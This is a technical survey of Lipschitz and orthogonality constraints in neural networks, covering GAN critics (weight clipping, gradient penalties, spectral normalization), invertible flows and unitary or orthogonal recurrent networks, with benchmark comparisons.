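Even an ideal critic has a useful gradient, so there is no need to limit how well it is trained. Arjovsky and colleagues update the critic five times for each generator update. In their experiments on bedroom photographs, the estimated distance fell as the images improved, so it was a useful measure of progress.

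### Clipping the weights

Arjovsky and colleagues keep the critic Lipschitz by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. They call this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but keep it because it is simple and works fairly well.

Weight clipping bounds the critic's Lipschitz constant, but the bound depends heavily on the architecture. A dense layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a spectral norm of 5.12 if every weight is 0.01, and the product of the norms over twelve such layers is about 325 million. With 64 inputs and outputs, the norm is 0.64 and the product is about 0.005. Gulrajani and colleagues tried clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in 12-layer critics on a small artificial dataset, and each time the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially as it propagated back through the layers.

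Clipping also makes the critic too simple. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows that very few clipped ReLU networks can reach the maximum slope that the threshold allows. In those that do, all the entries in each column of the first weight matrix equal either the upper or the lower limit. All the units in that layer then compute the same weighted sum, so the critic depends on only one feature of its input. In the experiments of Gulrajani and colleagues, the clipped weights concentrated at these two limits during training, and the critics learned crude approximations that missed much of the data's structure.

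### Penalizing the gradient

Gulrajani and colleagues leave the weights free and add a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

Each $\hat x$ is a random point on the line segment between a real and a generated image. This choice is motivated by the fact that the optimal critic has gradient norm 1 along segments between images paired by the optimal transport plan, although training pairs the images at random. The penalty raises gradient norms below 1 and lowers those above 1, whereas a Lipschitz constraint only limits them from above.

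The main benefit of the gradient penalty was that it trained reliably across architectures. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures, varying the depth, width, activations and normalization, and trained each on small ImageNet images with both the gradient penalty and the standard GAN loss. They measured image quality by Inception score, which uses a pretrained classifier to reward images that are individually recognizable and varied as a set. With the gradient penalty, 189 architectures passed a score threshold of 5, compared with 42 with the standard loss. At a threshold of 7, the counts were 109 and 6. Image quality was about the same for architectures that both methods could train.

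The gradient penalty doesn't guarantee that the critic is 1-Lipschitz, because it measures the critic's slope only at sampled points, and those points move as the generator changes. It also requires differentiating through a gradient. Müller, Klein and Weinmann (2019) found in *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* that this adds about 30% to the computation.

### Spectral normalization

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) again constrains the weights. It divides each weight matrix by a power-method estimate of its spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. This limits the network's slope everywhere, including far from any sample, while training still determines the size of the smaller singular values relative to the largest.

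They compared methods on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a more varied set of photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how much the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features differ between real and generated images, so lower is better.

| Constraint on the discriminator | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty, Wasserstein loss | 40.2 | 55.1 |
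| Gradient penalty, standard loss | 37.7 | – |
| Orthogonality penalty | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| Orthogonality penalty, ResNet | 23.8 | 42.4 |
| Spectral normalization, ResNet | 21.7 | 40.1 |

Spectral normalization clearly beat clipping and the gradient penalty. It also worked better at high learning rates, where the gradient penalty failed, and it took much less time on CIFAR-10.

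The results are closer between spectral normalization and the orthogonality penalty, which has the same form as the one in Parseval networks. In the smaller network, the two methods were level on CIFAR-10, and the orthogonality penalty did better on STL-10. In the ResNet, spectral normalization did better on both datasets. On ImageNet, the Inception score with the orthogonality penalty stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while the score with spectral normalization kept rising.

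Miyato and colleagues argue that orthogonality forces a discriminator to give every feature equal weight, including those it should discard. When they widened the last layers, the orthogonal version got worse and the spectrally normalized one did not. This supports their explanation, but they tested only a penalty that encourages orthogonality, not exactly orthogonal layers, and used only one dataset.

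### Breaking the bound helps

Miyato and colleagues normalize a convolution's reshaped kernel instead of the layer's full matrix, so their discriminators are not 1-Lipschitz. With 3 by 3 filters, the layer's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 3.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, tested whether dividing each layer by its true spectral norm would work better than the standard, looser normalization. On CIFAR-10, the gradients vanished and the Inception score dropped. Multiplying the strictly normalized weights by 1.75 brought both back to about the level of the looser version. Over seven layers, this factor compounds to about 50.

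Their explanation concerns the size of the weights. If the entries of a matrix are random and independent with mean zero, dividing by the spectral norm gives them a variance of at most one over the matrix's longer side. For most reshaped kernels, the longer side is the number of inputs to each unit. This scaling resembles LeCun initialization, a rule from the 1990s for choosing starting weights that keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. Spectral normalization maintains the scaling throughout training. The argument doesn't apply to the strict version, because the full matrix of a convolution repeats the same weights many times.

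Gradient attenuation in ReLU layers suggests a complementary reason, since a spectral norm somewhat above 1 compensates for the lost length.

Lin and colleagues also show that the best constant varies. Their method averages the norms of two reshapings of the weights. Without scaling, it failed on ImageNet, with an FID of 265. Multiplying the weights by a tuned constant lowered the FID to 69, compared with 75 for ordinary spectral normalization.

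With the Wasserstein loss, such a constant would only rescale the scores. But these networks use ordinary GAN losses, which flatten once the scores are large enough, so the constant determines how soon the discriminator stops learning from an image. The temperature plays a similar role in training 1-Lipschitz classifiers.

### How much looser constraints underestimate

Orthogonal critics do best when the goal is to estimate the Wasserstein distance itself. Apart from sampling error, any strictly 1-Lipschitz critic gives a lower bound on that distance, so the higher of two such estimates is more accurate.

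Anil and colleagues trained a GAN, froze its generator, and trained separate critics to estimate the distance between the generated images and the training set. Their critics were small dense networks, and they used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues did the same with convolutional critics on STL-10, using BCOP for the orthogonal layers and spectral normalization based on the layers' true norms.

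| Weights | Activation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ReLU | 0.95 | 1.12 | 7.06 |
| Spectral normalization | MaxMin | 1.36 | 1.62 | 7.39 |
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 | 8.28 |
| Orthogonal | MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 | 9.91 |

Orthogonal weights and MaxMin each raise the estimate, and using both raises it most. Sorting in groups of nine instead of pairs gave estimates of 2.31 on MNIST and 2.23 on CIFAR-10. The estimate from spectral normalization with ReLU was therefore at most 41% of the true distance on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

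The true distance is unknown in all of these experiments, so Anil and colleagues also built pairs of distributions with a distance of exactly 1, for which the ideal critic is a cone. With 128 inputs and three layers, the estimates were 0.51 for ReLU critics, 0.87 for MaxMin and 1.00 for FullSort. With 512 inputs and seven layers, they were 0.49, 0.88 and 1.00.

A critic that underestimates every score by the same factor would not hurt the generator, since halving the scores, for example, leaves the gradients pointing the same way. But Anil and colleagues found that ReLU critics can also get the function's shape wrong. When fitted to a surface with three cones, the networks gained slope by distorting the surface, which raising the Lipschitz constant can't fix. In principle, a better critic should therefore train a better generator.

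The evidence for this is limited. Li and colleagues kept the generator frozen, and Anil and colleagues trained a few Wasserstein GANs but left a proper evaluation to later work. Müller and colleagues studied the question directly. In their first experiments, Wasserstein GANs with spectral normalization alone did not converge, so they compared three ways of making the critic's weights orthogonal. They argue that the gradient penalty makes the learned distribution less faithful because it doesn't encourage a broad spread of singular values in the critic's weights, and they report that orthogonal weights help the critic generalize. However, the metric they designed uses the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance to evaluate the critic, so it doesn't directly measure whether the images improve.

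*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* says that orthogonal critics make training more stable and improve samples, citing Miyato and colleagues and Müller and colleagues. But Miyato and colleagues got better samples from spectral normalization than from an orthogonality penalty in their larger networks.

### What a critic needs

The generator uses only the critic's gradient at the images it has just produced, so that gradient must point in a helpful direction and be neither tiny nor huge. The critic's Lipschitz constant is not used after training, and if the critic is too steep somewhere, the next few updates can correct it. The critic's slope therefore has to be controlled, but its Lipschitz constant does not need a certified bound or a particular value.

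This would explain why soft penalties and loose normalization prevailed over exact constraints, but there are other possible reasons. The gradient penalty arrived two years before BCOP, and orthogonal convolutions require more computation. Early versions could only emulate strides and lacked transposed convolutions, which many generators use. These obstacles probably slowed adoption.

They don't explain why strict spectral normalization lost out to the loose version, though. The strict version was available by 2018, needs no orthogonalization, supports the same architectures and differs mainly in scale. Lin and colleagues had to exceed the bound to make it competitive, which is the best evidence that the exact constant is unimportant to a GAN.

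Even with a controlled Lipschitz constant, the critic needs enough training to keep up with the generator. Müller and colleagues found that a common shortcut, updating the critic once per generator update instead of five times, caused the generator to miss more of the variety in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of celebrity portraits.

Papers on orthogonal layers often cite BigGAN, a large image generator that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan published in 2018. Its orthogonal regularization applies to the generator, not the discriminator, and it is weaker than the name suggests:

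$$\beta\,\|W^\top W \odot (\mathbf{1} - I)\|_F^2.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones, so the penalty ignores the diagonal of $W^\top W$. It encourages the columns of $W$ to be perpendicular but does not constrain their lengths. For example, the penalty is zero for the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.1, which stretches one direction and shrinks the other.

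The regularization also had a different purpose. BigGAN can trade variety for quality by drawing $z$ from a narrower range than in training, but without the regularization this caused visible artefacts in most models. The regularization raised the share of models that tolerated the narrower range from 16% to 60%. For stability, BigGAN used spectral normalization in both networks. Brock and colleagues also found that a gradient penalty strong enough to make training fully stable cut the Inception score by 45%, so controlling the slope more tightly does not always improve results.

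### Gradient penalties without a target slope

Many later GANs use a penalty called R1, which pushes the slope towards 0 instead of 1:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big].$$

The two-point example shows why. The ideal Wasserstein critic has slope 1 even when the generated point is very close to the real one, so a generator that takes steps of a fixed size will oscillate around the real point. Suppose instead that the critic is a straight line with slope $s$ and maximizes the gap $sd$ minus the R1 penalty $\gamma s^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance between the points. The best slope is then $s = d/\gamma$, which shrinks to zero as the generated point approaches the real one. This slope exceeds 1 whenever $d$ is larger than $\gamma$, so the critic has no preset Lipschitz constant.

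R3GAN (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, January 2025) is a recent example. It scores real and generated images in pairs and uses both R1 and R2, which applies the same penalty to generated images. In their tests on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged with R1 alone but succeeded with both penalties. R3GAN has no normalization layers, and it outperformed StyleGAN2, a much more elaborate GAN, on several standard datasets.

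Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation, but discriminators are still useful for making diffusion models faster. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many steps. Distillation trains a second model to do the same in one or a few steps, and a discriminator can push the second model's output towards real data.

The discriminator's slope still needs control. APT, a 2025 method for generating video in a single step, uses a discriminator so large that the R1 penalty, which requires differentiating through the discriminator's gradient, is impractical with standard training software. APT instead penalizes the squared difference between the discriminator's scores for a real sample and for a slightly noisy copy. This measures how far the score moves when the input changes slightly, which a Lipschitz constant bounds, but only for one random pair of points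 at a time. Without this term, training collapsed.

### Orthogonal layers in normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a generative model made of invertible layers. The whole network $f$ maps an image to a point in a space where the data should follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density $p_Z$. To generate an image, the model draws a random point and runs the network backwards. Unlike a GAN, a flow also gives the probability density of any image:

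$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log|\det J_f(x)|.$$

The determinant of the Jacobian $J_f$ measures how much $f$ expands or shrinks volume around $x$. Computing it takes too long for a general network, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute.

A 1×1 convolution multiplies the channel values at each pixel by the same square matrix $W$. On an image of $h \times w$ pixels, it adds $hw\log|\det W|$ to the log-determinant of the network's Jacobian. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1, its determinant is 0.2, and on a 32 by 32 image it adds $1{,}024 \times \log 0.2 \approx -1{,}648$. An orthogonal matrix has a determinant of 1 or −1, so it adds zero.

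An orthogonal 1×1 convolution is easy to invert because its inverse is its transpose. The same holds for larger orthogonal convolutions with equal input and output sizes. Their inverses are transposed convolutions with filters of the same width, whereas inverting an ordinary convolution can require a filter that spans the whole image.

Glow, an influential flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, initializes its 1×1 convolutions as random rotations, but training can change them. Factorizing the weight matrix $W$ into triangular matrices makes its determinant easy to compute, so keeping $W$ orthogonal would save little computation.

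A normalizing flow can't use orthogonal layers alone, because rotating a standard Gaussian gives the same Gaussian. It needs other layers to change the distribution's shape. Glow uses coupling layers, which scale and shift half of the channels by amounts that an ordinary network computes from the other half. Coupling layers are invertible whatever that network computes, so the network needs no Lipschitz constraint.

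### Running a residual block backwards

Invertible residual networks, which Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, need a Lipschitz constraint to guarantee invertibility. Each block computes $y = x + g(x)$, as in an ordinary ResNet, but the Lipschitz constant $c$ of $g$ must be strictly below 1. A constant of exactly 1 is not enough, because it would allow $g(x) = -x$, which makes the block map every input to zero.

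To recover $x$ from $y$, start with a guess $x_0$ and repeat

$$x_{k+1} = y - g(x_k).$$

The true input satisfies $x = y - g(x)$. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$\|x_{k+1} - x\| = \|g(x_k) - g(x)\| \le c\,\|x_k - x\|,$$

so every step multiplies the error by at most $c$. Take $g(x) = 0.5x$ and $y = 3$, for which the answer is 2. Starting from 3, the guesses are 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, and the error halves each time.

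Shrinking the error a thousandfold takes about 10 steps at $c = 0.5$, since $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, and about 66 steps at $c = 0.9$. Each step evaluates $g$ once.

The determinant requires an approximation too. Because the Jacobian $J_g$ has a spectral norm below 1, the series

$$\log\det(I + J_g) = \mathrm{tr}(J_g) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J_g^2)}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J_g^3)}{3} - \cdots$$

converges, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying by random vectors gives estimates of these sums without ever forming the matrix. A smaller $c$ helps here as well. With a single input and $J_g = -0.5$, three terms give −0.667, close to the true −0.693. With $J_g = -0.9$ they give −1.55, and the true value is −2.30.

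The loose normalization that works for GANs is unsafe here, because the iteration may diverge if the reshaped kernel gives $c = 0.9$ but the layer's true constant is 2.7. Behrmann and colleagues therefore estimate the spectral norm of the convolution itself. They don't use orthogonal layers, although *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes orthogonal convolutions as the basis of these networks. An orthogonal $g$ would have a constant of exactly 1, so it would have to be scaled down first.

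### What these flows can't represent

A block with constant $c$ multiplies every distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. Functions with such lower and upper bounds are called bi-Lipschitz. The bounds restrict what one block can do, and some functions are impossible to represent at any depth.

A residual block $x + g(x)$ rotates the plane by an angle $\alpha$ when $g(x) = (R - I)x$, which has Lipschitz constant $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. This is below 1 only for angles under 60 degrees, so a half-turn takes at least four rotation blocks. Reflections are impossible. The determinant of $I + J_g$ is always positive, because shrinking $J_g$ gradually to zero turns $I + J_g$ into the identity without ever making it singular. Any composition of blocks therefore also has a positive determinant, while a reflection has a negative one. This does no harm when modelling densities, because a Gaussian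 and its mirror image are the same.

Separated clusters cause more trouble. Suppose one-dimensional data form two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and 4. The flow has to map them onto a single Gaussian, so it must squeeze the nearly empty gap between them. Because each block is increasing in one dimension, only one map does this exactly, and its slope at the midpoint is the ratio of the two densities there:

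$$f'(0) = \frac{e^{-8}}{1} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}981}.$$

Each block can shrink distances at most tenfold at $c = 0.9$ and twofold at $c = 0.5$, so the flow needs at least 4 blocks at 0.9 and 12 at 0.5. If every block must reduce its inversion error a thousandfold, generating a sample takes at least 264 evaluations of $g$ at 0.9 and 120 at 0.5. Sampling may therefore be faster with the tighter constraint, despite the extra depth.

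The required shrinkage grows very quickly with the separation between clusters. With the clusters at −8 and 8, the gap must shrink by a factor of about 80 trillion, which takes at least 47 blocks at $c = 0.5$. A flow with fewer blocks has to leave some probability between the clusters, so it will occasionally generate samples that resemble neither. Verine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) used this kind of argument to derive lower bounds on the error of any bi-Lipschitz flow for several difficult distributions.

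Despite these limits, invertible residual networks competed with other flows for a time. Residual Flows, an improved version from 2019, encoded CIFAR-10 images in 3.28 bits per colour value, compared with 3.35 for Glow. But a different kind of flow later revived interest in the field. TarFlow, from late 2024, was the first standalone flow to produce images comparable to those of diffusion models. It uses transformers to scale and shift each patch of an image by amounts that depend only on earlier patches, so it is invertible by design and needs no Lipschitz constraint.

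A weaker condition applies to flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. It generates an image by moving a random point along a learned velocity field. If that field is Lipschitz in the position, exactly one path passes through each point, and following it backwards leads back to the starting point. Any finite Lipschitz constant is enough for this, so these models don't need 1-Lipschitz layers.

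## Recurrent networks: carrying a signal over many steps

A recurrent network reads the items $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of a sequence with the same weights at every step and stores what it has read in a list of numbers $h_t$, the hidden state:

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b).$$

The recurrent matrix $W$ carries the old state forward, $V$ brings in the new item, and $\sigma$ is the activation.

### Backpropagation through time

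Training uses backpropagation through time, which treats the $T$ steps as $T$ layers of a deep network with shared weights. It works backward from the last step to the first, and the gradient for $W$ is the sum of the contributions from all steps.

The Jacobian of one step is $D_t W$, where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. If the loss depends only on the final state, the gradient that reaches step $t$ is

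$$\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} = (W^\top D_{t+1})(W^\top D_{t+2})\cdots(W^\top D_T)\,\nabla_{h_T}\mathcal{L}.$$

If each step multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, about 0.00003 of the original length remains after 100 steps. A multiplier of 1.1 makes the gradient about 14,000 times longer over the same number of steps, and a multiplier of 1 keeps its length unchanged.

Before orthogonal networks, the standard remedy for vanishing gradients was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It carries its memory forward mostly by addition and multiplies it by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from each input. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler version. Gradients can still explode in these networks, so researchers usually also cap their length.

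In *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015) proposed making $W$ norm-preserving instead. If $W$ is orthogonal, only the activations can change the gradient's length, and ReLU can't increase it because its slope never exceeds 1. Gradients therefore can't explode, however long the sequence. They can still vanish, because this argument only bounds their length from above.

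An orthogonal recurrent matrix also doesn't make the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The inputs can change at every step, and the state accumulates those changes. If $V$ has spectral norm 1 and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, the final state can move by up to $\sqrt{T}$ times the norm of the change to the whole sequence. For a 784-pixel image read one pixel at a time, that factor is 28.

### Six designs for the recurrent matrix

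Arjovsky and colleagues use complex numbers and a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one. Their network, the uRNN, multiplies eight simple unitary factors:

$$W = D_3 R_2 \mathcal{F}^{-1} D_2 \Pi R_1 \mathcal{F} D_1.$$

Here each $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rotates every coordinate in the complex plane, each $R$ is a reflection, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\Pi$ is a fixed permutation of the coordinates. With $n$ units, the product has only $7n$ trained parameters and takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations to apply.

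Their activation, modReLU, adds a trained number $b$ to a complex number's size and keeps its direction, but returns zero if the new size would be negative. With $b = -0.2$, it turns $0.6 + 0.8i$ into $0.48 + 0.64i$. The proof about exploding gradients no longer applies if training makes $b$ positive. With $b = 0.1$, for example, the inputs 0.001 and −0.001 become 0.101 and −0.101, which are about 100 times as far apart.

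*Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wisdom, Powers and colleagues, 2016) showed that the eight factors can't produce every unitary matrix. The set of $n \times n$ unitary matrices has $n^2$ dimensions, and a smooth formula with fewer parameters can't cover it. The original uRNN has $7n$ parameters, which is too few for any $n$ above 7. With 512 units, it has 3,584 parameters for a set of 262,144 dimensions. Wisdom and colleagues instead store the full matrix and update it with the Cayley transform.

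Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections*, returned to real numbers. They proved that a unitary network with $n$ complex units is equivalent to an orthogonal one with $2n$ real units and a special block structure. Their network, the oRNN, builds $W$ from $m$ reflections. Fewer reflections take less time to compute, but $W$ doesn't change any vector perpendicular to all $m$ reflection directions. One experiment used 128 units and 16 reflections, so $W$ acted as the identity on at least 112 dimensions.

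The scoRNN of Helfrich, Willmott and Ye (2017), in *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform*, multiplies the Cayley transform by a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and minus ones:

$$W = (I + A)^{-1}(I - A)D.$$

The signs in $D$ avoid the plain transform's problem with eigenvalues at or near −1. Without them, a two-by-two matrix with an eigenvalue whose real part is −0.99999 requires an entry of 447 in $A$. With a suitable $D$, any orthogonal matrix can be represented with entries of $A$ between −1 and 1. Helfrich and colleagues fix $D$ before training, so the number of minus ones is another setting to tune. They got the best results with minus ones on a tenth of the diagonal for images read row by row and on half of it for images with shuffled pixels.

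In *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019) build their expRNN with the matrix exponential, which reaches every rotation without such a choice. The sixth design, *projUNN*, approximates the gradient by a matrix of low rank $k$. Kiani, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) report that this works about as well as earlier methods, even at rank 1.

| Design | How it builds $W$ | Operations for one sequence and update | Matrices it can reach |
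|---|---|---|---|
| uRNN | Eight simple factors | $Tn\log n$ | Not all unitary ones if $n > 7$ |
| Full-capacity uRNN | Cayley update | $Tn^2 + n^3$ | All unitary |
| oRNN | $m$ reflections | $Tnm$ | All orthogonal if $m = n$ |
| scoRNN | Cayley transform times signs | $Tn^2 + n^3$ | All orthogonal, with suitable signs |
| expRNN | Matrix exponential | $Tn^2 + n^3$ | All rotations |
| projUNN | Low-rank update | $Tn^2 + kn^2$ | All unitary |

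A recurrent network does the $n^3$ computation of $W$ only once per update, then uses $W$ at every step of every sequence in the batch. With 128 sequences of 784 steps and 512 units, applying $W$ takes about 200 times as many operations as one $n^3$ computation. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio noticed no slowdown at this width. But Helfrich and colleagues measured 11.2 minutes per pass through the data for a 512-unit scoRNN and 2.4 minutes for a plain recurrent network. They suspected that the plain network benefited from code built into their software.

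Rounding errors also affect the designs differently. In a test by Helfrich and colleagues, the full-capacity uRNN's matrix gradually became less unitary, because each update multiplies the previous matrix and carries over its rounding errors. The scoRNN's matrix stayed orthogonal to machine precision because every update recomputes it from $A$.

### The copying and adding tests

The copying task tests only memory. The network reads ten symbols drawn from eight kinds, then a long run of blanks, then a marker, and must then output the ten symbols in order. A network with no memory can at best output blanks until the marker and then guess the ten symbols at random. This gives an average loss of $10\ln 8/(T+20)$, or about 0.020 with a delay of $T = 1{,}000$.

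Arjovsky and colleagues compared networks with about 6,500 parameters each at delays of 100 to 500 steps. The uRNN solved the task at every delay, while the LSTM beat the memoryless loss only at 100 steps. Wisdom and colleagues extended the delay to 1,000 and 2,000 steps, where both the LSTM and the original uRNN stayed at the memoryless loss. The full-capacity uRNN reached zero loss at both delays, after about 2,000 training steps for the 1,000-step delay and more than 5,000 for the 2,000-step delay.

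Later comparisons gave conflicting results for the longer delay. Helfrich and colleagues found that both scoRNN and the full-capacity uRNN solved the task. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio reported that only expRNN converged fully and that scoRNN's training was unstable, even though they ran the published code with its recommended settings.

The copying task suits orthogonal matrices unusually well, because a network with no activation can solve it by rotation alone. If $W^{T+10} = I$, each symbol's contribution to the hidden state returns to its original form after $T + 10$ steps, when the network must output that symbol. The other nine symbols are then at different points in their rotation, so with enough dimensions the output layer can tell them apart. Success on this task is weak evidence of how well a network will do on tasks that require it to transform what it remembers.

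In the adding task, the network reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two. The baseline of always answering 1 has a mean squared error of 0.167. The uRNN had no clear advantage over the LSTM on this task. Both did well up to 400 steps, and at 750 steps both beat the baseline but did not get close to zero error. The LSTM's answers at 750 steps had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number, so it had stored that number and mostly ignored the second.

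The LSTM's results on this task depend heavily on its size and tuning. Mhammedi and colleagues gave an LSTM about 3,600 parameters, and it never beat the baseline at 400 or 800 steps, while an oRNN of the same size beat the baseline within 5,000 training steps. Helfrich and colleagues used about 15,000 parameters and, for each length, tuned how strongly the LSTM initially tended to keep its memory. Their LSTM's error fell sharply at 200, 400 and 750 steps.

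### Reading images one pixel at a time

Researchers tested the network on real data by feeding it the 784 pixels of each MNIST image one by one and having it classify the digit at the end. In the permuted version, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so neighbouring pixels may be hundreds of steps apart. The table gives each design's best accuracy and that of the best LSTM in the same paper.

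| Design | Permuted | LSTM, permuted | In order | LSTM, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uRNN | 91.4% | 88% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Full-capacity uRNN | 94.1% | 91.7% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| scoRNN | 96.6% | 92.9% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| expRNN | 96.6% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 91.9% |

Orthogonal and unitary networks are consistently more accurate than LSTMs on shuffled pixels, by 2 to 5 percentage points. With the pixels in order, the LSTM is more accurate in three of the four papers. The exception is probably due to a weak LSTM baseline. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio list 91.9% for an LSTM with 512 units, but Helfrich and colleagues got 98.5% from one of the same size.

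Being able to represent every unitary matrix also mattered less than expected from the theory. Wisdom and colleagues tested two networks on shuffled pixels, each with about 16,000 parameters. The restricted uRNN had room for 512 units and scored 93.3%, while the full-capacity version had room for only 116 and scored 92.1%.

The models differed most on speech, where the task was to predict the next 16 milliseconds of a recording from the TIMIT collection. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio report a squared error of 4.38 for expRNN, compared with 7.36 for scoRNN and 12.62 for the LSTM. They warn that the two earlier implementations they could inspect handled recordings of different lengths incorrectly. A lower error didn't always mean better sound. In the scoRNN study, the full-capacity uRNN had about twice scoRNN's error but did slightly better on two measures of how clear speech sounds to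 people.

Gated networks did at least as well as orthogonal ones on text. Mhammedi and colleagues trained an oRNN and an LSTM of equal size to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences. The two networks tied at predicting the next character, and the LSTM was slightly better at predicting five characters ahead. This contrast matters because language, unlike copying, requires a network to keep some information and discard the rest.

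### Activations still shrink the gradient

Arjovsky and colleagues tracked gradients during training on the adding task. At the start of training, when modReLU has no effect, the uRNN passed gradients back perfectly. After 100 training steps, its gradients also shrank, but more slowly than those of the other networks. In a similar test with scoRNN, Helfrich and colleagues found that the gradient fell about tenfold over 500 steps.

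In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov and colleagues tested how the activation affects a network's ability to copy across 1,000 steps. Their activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope. The networks failed with slopes of 0.5 and 0.7 but succeeded with a slope of 1, which amounts to no activation. When training could adjust the slope, it rose from 0.7 to 0.96.

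An activation that preserves length avoids the problem. Vorontsov and colleagues tried OPLU, which sorts pairs of units just as MaxMin does, and their network did as well on the copying task as it did with no activation. Mhammedi and colleagues' oRNN could not match the uRNN on this task when it used a leaky ReLU or modReLU, but it came close with OPLU.

### Does a small departure from orthogonality help?

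Vorontsov and colleagues also tested loosening the orthogonality constraint. They wrote $W$ as $USV^\top$, kept $U$ and $V$ orthogonal, and let the singular values in $S$ vary within a margin $m$ around 1. All the networks in the table below used tanh.

| Allowed singular values | Permuted MNIST | MNIST in order |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 91.4% | 94.1% |
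| 0 to 2 | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Any, orthogonal start | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| Any, ordinary random start | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| LSTM | 92.6% | 97.3% |

A margin of 0.1 gained 8 points on shuffled pixels and 17 on ordered ones. In the worst case, it lets a signal grow by a factor of about $10^{32}$ over 784 steps. Training still worked because the singular values mostly stayed well inside their limits and the state rarely pointed along the direction of greatest stretch.

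Other results from the study suggest that departing from orthogonality helped mostly by correcting for the activation, which brought the step as a whole closer to preserving length. Tanh shrinks signals, and with a margin available the singular values rose to an average of about 1.05, which would offset the shrinkage. Multiplying the input to tanh by 1.05 made a strictly orthogonal network nearly as accurate as the best one. With OPLU instead of tanh, all margins did equally well on shuffled pixels, at over 90%.

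A looser constraint did speed up learning on some tasks. On a 1,000-step adding task with ReLU, neither the strictly orthogonal network nor the one with no limits made progress, but networks with margins of 1 to 100 did. On the copying task, wider margins sped up training at delays of up to 1,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, margins above 0.001 slowed training, and the network without limits failed. Vorontsov and colleagues also replaced the hard limits with penalties that pull the singular values towards 1. Networks trained faster with weak penalties than with strong ones, but removing the penalty made training unstable.

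### A norm-preserving state can't forget

A recurrent network with an orthogonal matrix and no activation function can be run backwards exactly, so it never erases information. Suppose it receives one useful input vector and then 99 irrelevant ones, all of length 1 and in random directions. The irrelevant vectors add up to a vector of length about 10, which makes the useful one hard to recover unless the network has learned to store it in separate directions.

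*Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units* (2017) reports that orthogonal and unitary recurrent networks can fill their memory with useless information, and that the unitary RNN "fails catastrophically" on a denoising task that requires forgetting. *Kronecker Recurrent Units* (2017) also lists retained noise as a drawback of strict unitarity, along with difficult optimization.

(Reversibility has a possible use. Backpropagation through time must normally store every hidden state, which fills memory on long sequences. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that with an invertible activation, a unitary network could recompute its earlier states during the backward pass instead.)

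Gated orthogonal units put the orthogonal matrix inside a GRU, whose gates can discard old information while the matrix preserves the length of what passes through it. *Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation* (2022) takes this approach, using a Cayley transform to keep the matrix orthogonal. The gates reintroduce contraction only where the network has learned to apply it. However, the full unit no longer strictly guarantees that length is preserved, because gates that depend on the state add terms to the Jacobian.

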